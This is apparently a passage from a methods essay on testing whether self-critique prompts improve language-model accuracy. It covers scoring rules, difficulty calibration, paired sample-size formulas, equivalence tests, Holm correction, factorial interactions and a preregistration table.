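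The scoring rule has to be fixed too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a final answer from a model's reply, and measured accuracy on school maths rose from 23 to 57 percent. Replies that the scoring program cannot parse can also distort a comparison. In the mammogram test by Hu and colleagues, the analysis dropped five of 64 replies to the minimal prompt for this reason, and none of the replies to the full prompt. Counting such replies as wrong, and reporting their number, would prevent a prompt from scoring higher because they were dropped.

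### Tasks, models and wordings

If a model already gets 95 percent of 4,000 questions right, only 200 wrong answers are left to measure correction on. A correction rate of 15 percent would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. At 60 percent accuracy there are 1,600 wrong answers, and the uncertainty falls below 2 points.

Easy questions also give an advantage to prompts that leave answers unchanged. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. The loss was 2.6 percent on easy questions and 1.1 percent on hard ones.

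A sensible target is around 60 percent accuracy on the first answers, but a question's difficulty depends on the model. *NOLLI* (2026) generates puzzles to match chosen levels of difficulty. On cipher puzzles tuned for Qwen3.5-27B, that model solved 73 percent of the easy ones, 55 percent of the medium and 22 percent of the hard, while a DeepSeek model solved 93, 91 and 49 percent. The experimenter should therefore select questions separately for each model, using pilot answers that the trial then discards. If the pilot answers were also used as the saved first answers, the selection would favour questions the model had got wrong by bad luck, and any retry would appear to improve accuracy.

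Everyday questions will usually be easier than these. A developer can put the measured rates into the break-even formula along with the accuracy of their own model's first answers, but Reitich found that rates pooled over different groups of tasks can predict badly when the mix changes. The trial should therefore report the rates for each level of difficulty and each type of task. The type of task also affects which steps help. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) switched four aids for a coding agent on and off. A check that blocked unfinished work helped most with a simulator where the agent tended to omit files, while reference notes and search helped most where it tended to choose wrong values.

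The trial would need at least three models: a reasoning model, a strong model that answers directly, and a small open one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that a model whose first answers were 94 percent accurate corrected 16.7 percent of its errors, while two weaker models corrected 26.8 and 29.1 percent of theirs. Each model's results would need to be reported separately, because an average could hide a step that helps one model and harms another.

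A single wording of "list reasons it may be wrong" could succeed or fail because of one word. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) divides a prompt into slots, writes several texts for each slot, and estimates their effects by regression. The trial could use five wordings of each step, written by different people. For every question, the program would pick one wording per step at random and use it in every version of the prompt that includes that step, so that adding or removing one step never changes the wording of another. An instruction's position may matter too. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) retested the effects of adjectives in prompts by moving the instruction to the end and by rewriting it as a persona.

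### How many questions

When two prompts revise the same saved answers, most questions tell them apart only slightly or not at all, because both final answers are right or both are wrong. The information comes from the questions on which exactly one prompt succeeds. If *p* is the share of such questions and *d* is the difference in accuracy to detect, the number of questions needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*/*d*²

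The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. If two prompts disagree on 10 percent of questions, detecting a 2-point difference takes 7.84 × 0.10/0.0004 = 1,960 questions. They would disagree on 196 of them, with the better prompt producing the right answer on about 118 and the other prompt on about 78.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If each prompt had a separate set of questions and accuracy near 60 percent, the same comparison would take about 9,400 questions per prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free", since researchers need only compare results question by question.

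### Repeated answers and new questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, so running each question ten times is not equivalent to using ten times as many questions.

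In one of Miller's examples, a model answers each of a test's 198 questions once, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower that to 7.5 points, but by the same formula even unlimited answers per question could not lower it below about 6.6. Detecting a smaller difference would require more questions. Treating the 1,980 answers as independent would greatly overstate the test's precision.

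*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a standardised effect above 30 for one comparison, calculated from three repeated runs. In a therapy trial, 0.5 would be moderate. The runs used the same problems and barely differed, so the calculation divided by a standard deviation close to zero. The paper warns against reading the figure as an ordinary effect size and recommends a paired test on its 5,000 problems instead.

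A self-critique trial has an extra source of randomness because the saved draft is also a random draw. Ten reviews of one draft show only how reliably a prompt handles that draft. If the draft happens to contain an unusual mistake, all ten reviews start from it. Money for extra calls is better spent on new questions first, then on new drafts of the same questions.

### How precise is the null result for the coding skill?

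İşcan found a tie between the full coding skill and its bare headings on 164 problems, though their results differed on 24 of them. The standard error of the difference is √24/164, or 3.0 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval extends about 6 points in either direction. The data are therefore compatible with the procedure raising or lowering the score by about 6 points.

If the procedure truly added 2 points, a test of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. The true difference would have to be at least 8.4 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. İşcan rightly describes the two prompts as "not separating" rather than equivalent, because the result is good evidence against a large benefit from the procedure but almost no evidence about a small one.

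Averaging the pass rates of the eight programs for each problem, instead of scoring only the best of the eight, would probably have narrowed the interval. Wang estimates that on the 164 problems of the original HumanEval, a difference between two typical models in a paired comparison must be 8 points to be significant when each model answers each problem once, and 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged.

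### Testing for equivalence

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests to distinguish prompts that work equally well from a difference the trial was too small to detect. With a 2-point margin, one test checks whether the data rule out the scaffold being better by 2 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out its being worse by 2 points or more. If the data rule out both, the prompts are equivalent for practical purposes. At the 5 percent level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to fall inside the margin.

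By that rule, İşcan's 90 percent interval of about ±4.9 points would just fit inside the study's margin of 5 points. İşcan used the stricter 95 percent interval, which doesn't fit. Both intervals are much too wide for a margin of 2 points.

The margin should be the smallest difference that would change what someone does, as Lakens advises for such bounds in general (*Equivalence Tests*, 2017). A two-point difference is 20 more right answers per thousand questions, which a developer might consider worth a few hundred extra tokens per question. Someone checking drug doses might want a half-point margin, but that would take 16 times as many questions.

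A difference can also be real but negligible. *NOLLI* used a 10-point equivalence margin to compare scores in English and Korean. Four models had statistically significant differences between the two languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, so their scores still counted as equivalent.

Showing equivalence takes slightly more questions than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, the multiplier for 80 percent power is (1.645 + 1.28)², or about 8.56. Singh's planning tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28, so they understate the number of questions needed and give only about 60 percent power in that case.

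| Questions on which the prompts disagree | Needed to detect a 2-point difference | Needed to show equivalence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 4,280 |

At İşcan's disagreement rate of 14.6 percent, showing equivalence would take about 3,130 problems, or 19 times as many as the benchmark contains.

Researchers rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Without such a margin, equal scores are weak evidence. In 128 of 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right.

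### Twelve tests and their interactions

Estimating the effect of each of four steps in three models requires 12 tests of accuracy. If no step worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 46 percent. İşcan did not correct for this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes Holm's correction, which for 12 tests checks whether the smallest *p*-value is below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't. Calibration and admissions are separate questions, so each can have its own correction.

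At 10 percent disagreement, the strictest threshold raises the requirement to about 3,440 questions to detect a 2-point difference and 3,840 to show equivalence. Four thousand questions per model would cover both. Running sixteen versions and a placebo on every question would take 68,000 reviews per model. Hu's team put the cost of its smallest useful experiment at about $15 for 150 calls. At that price, the reviews would cost $6,800 per model, not including the fresh answers and follow-up questions.

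Detecting an interaction, measured as the gap between two effects, takes roughly four times as many questions as detecting a main effect of the same size. Suppose listing adds 5 points when the prompt has no checking step and 1 point when it does. The main effect is the average, 3 points, and the interaction is the 4-point gap. *The OPTIMISE study protocol*, for a trial of diabetes care with the same 16-condition layout, describes interactions as having the same power as main effects. That is true on the protocol's scale, where the interaction is half the gap, or 2 points here. With 4,000 questions, the self-critique trial could detect gaps of about 4 points.

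The trial should also report all 16 results, because average effects can hide overlap between steps. If any one step raised accuracy from 60 to 65 percent and further steps added nothing, all eight versions with a given step would score 65, but so would seven of the eight without it. Each step's average effect would then be only 0.6 points. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* counts the assessment of treatments that are unlikely to interact as a particular strength of factorial designs, but scaffold steps probably interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) adds a useful check, which is to sum the steps' separate effects and compare the total with the gain from the full scaffold. If the steps alone add 2, 3, 3 and 0 points but the full scaffold adds 5, overlap has reduced the gain by 3 points.

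### Preregistration

Before the first confirmatory call, the researchers should publish the prompts, questions, answer key, scoring program, margin and list of tests. Hu's team also published a digital fingerprint of each prompt file, which would reveal any later edit. They spread the calls over about two weeks so that a temporary change in the service would not affect the whole experiment. İşcan recommends that replications also have an outside party timestamp their plan.

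The margin needs particular care because it is easy to choose one that the results already satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activity, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the outcomes were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper labelled the analysis exploratory.

The plan should also specify which results would favour each view. In the table below, "beats" means a significant advantage after correction, and "matches" means equivalence within 2 points. Results are for accuracy unless marked otherwise.

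| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A step helps in most of its wordings, and the full scaffold beats the generic prompt, the placebo and the vote | Specific steps |
| Listing and checking help only when the prompt contains both | Specific steps, working as a pair |
| Any one step matches all four, the placebo matches them too, and all beat the generic prompt and the vote | Any structured prompt to reflect |
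| The generic prompt matches the full scaffold, and both beat the vote and the first answers | Reflection without any need for structure, a broader claim than the second view |
| The vote over fresh answers matches or beats every review prompt, and beats the first answers | Another attempt |
| After the message that an answer was wrong, a fresh start corrects as many answers as the scaffold | An error signal |
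| No arm beats the saved first answers | None of the three, since there is no gain to explain |
| A step lowers both the correction and introduction rates and leaves accuracy unchanged | None of the three; the step makes the model revise less |
| Steps leave accuracy unchanged but improve both the Brier score and the AUROC | Specific steps for calibration only |
| True and false admissions rise by the same amount | No view about honesty; the model confesses more readily |
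| A step helps the small model but makes no difference to the reasoning model | Specific steps for some models only |
| The interval includes both zero and differences larger than 2 points | No view; the trial was too small |
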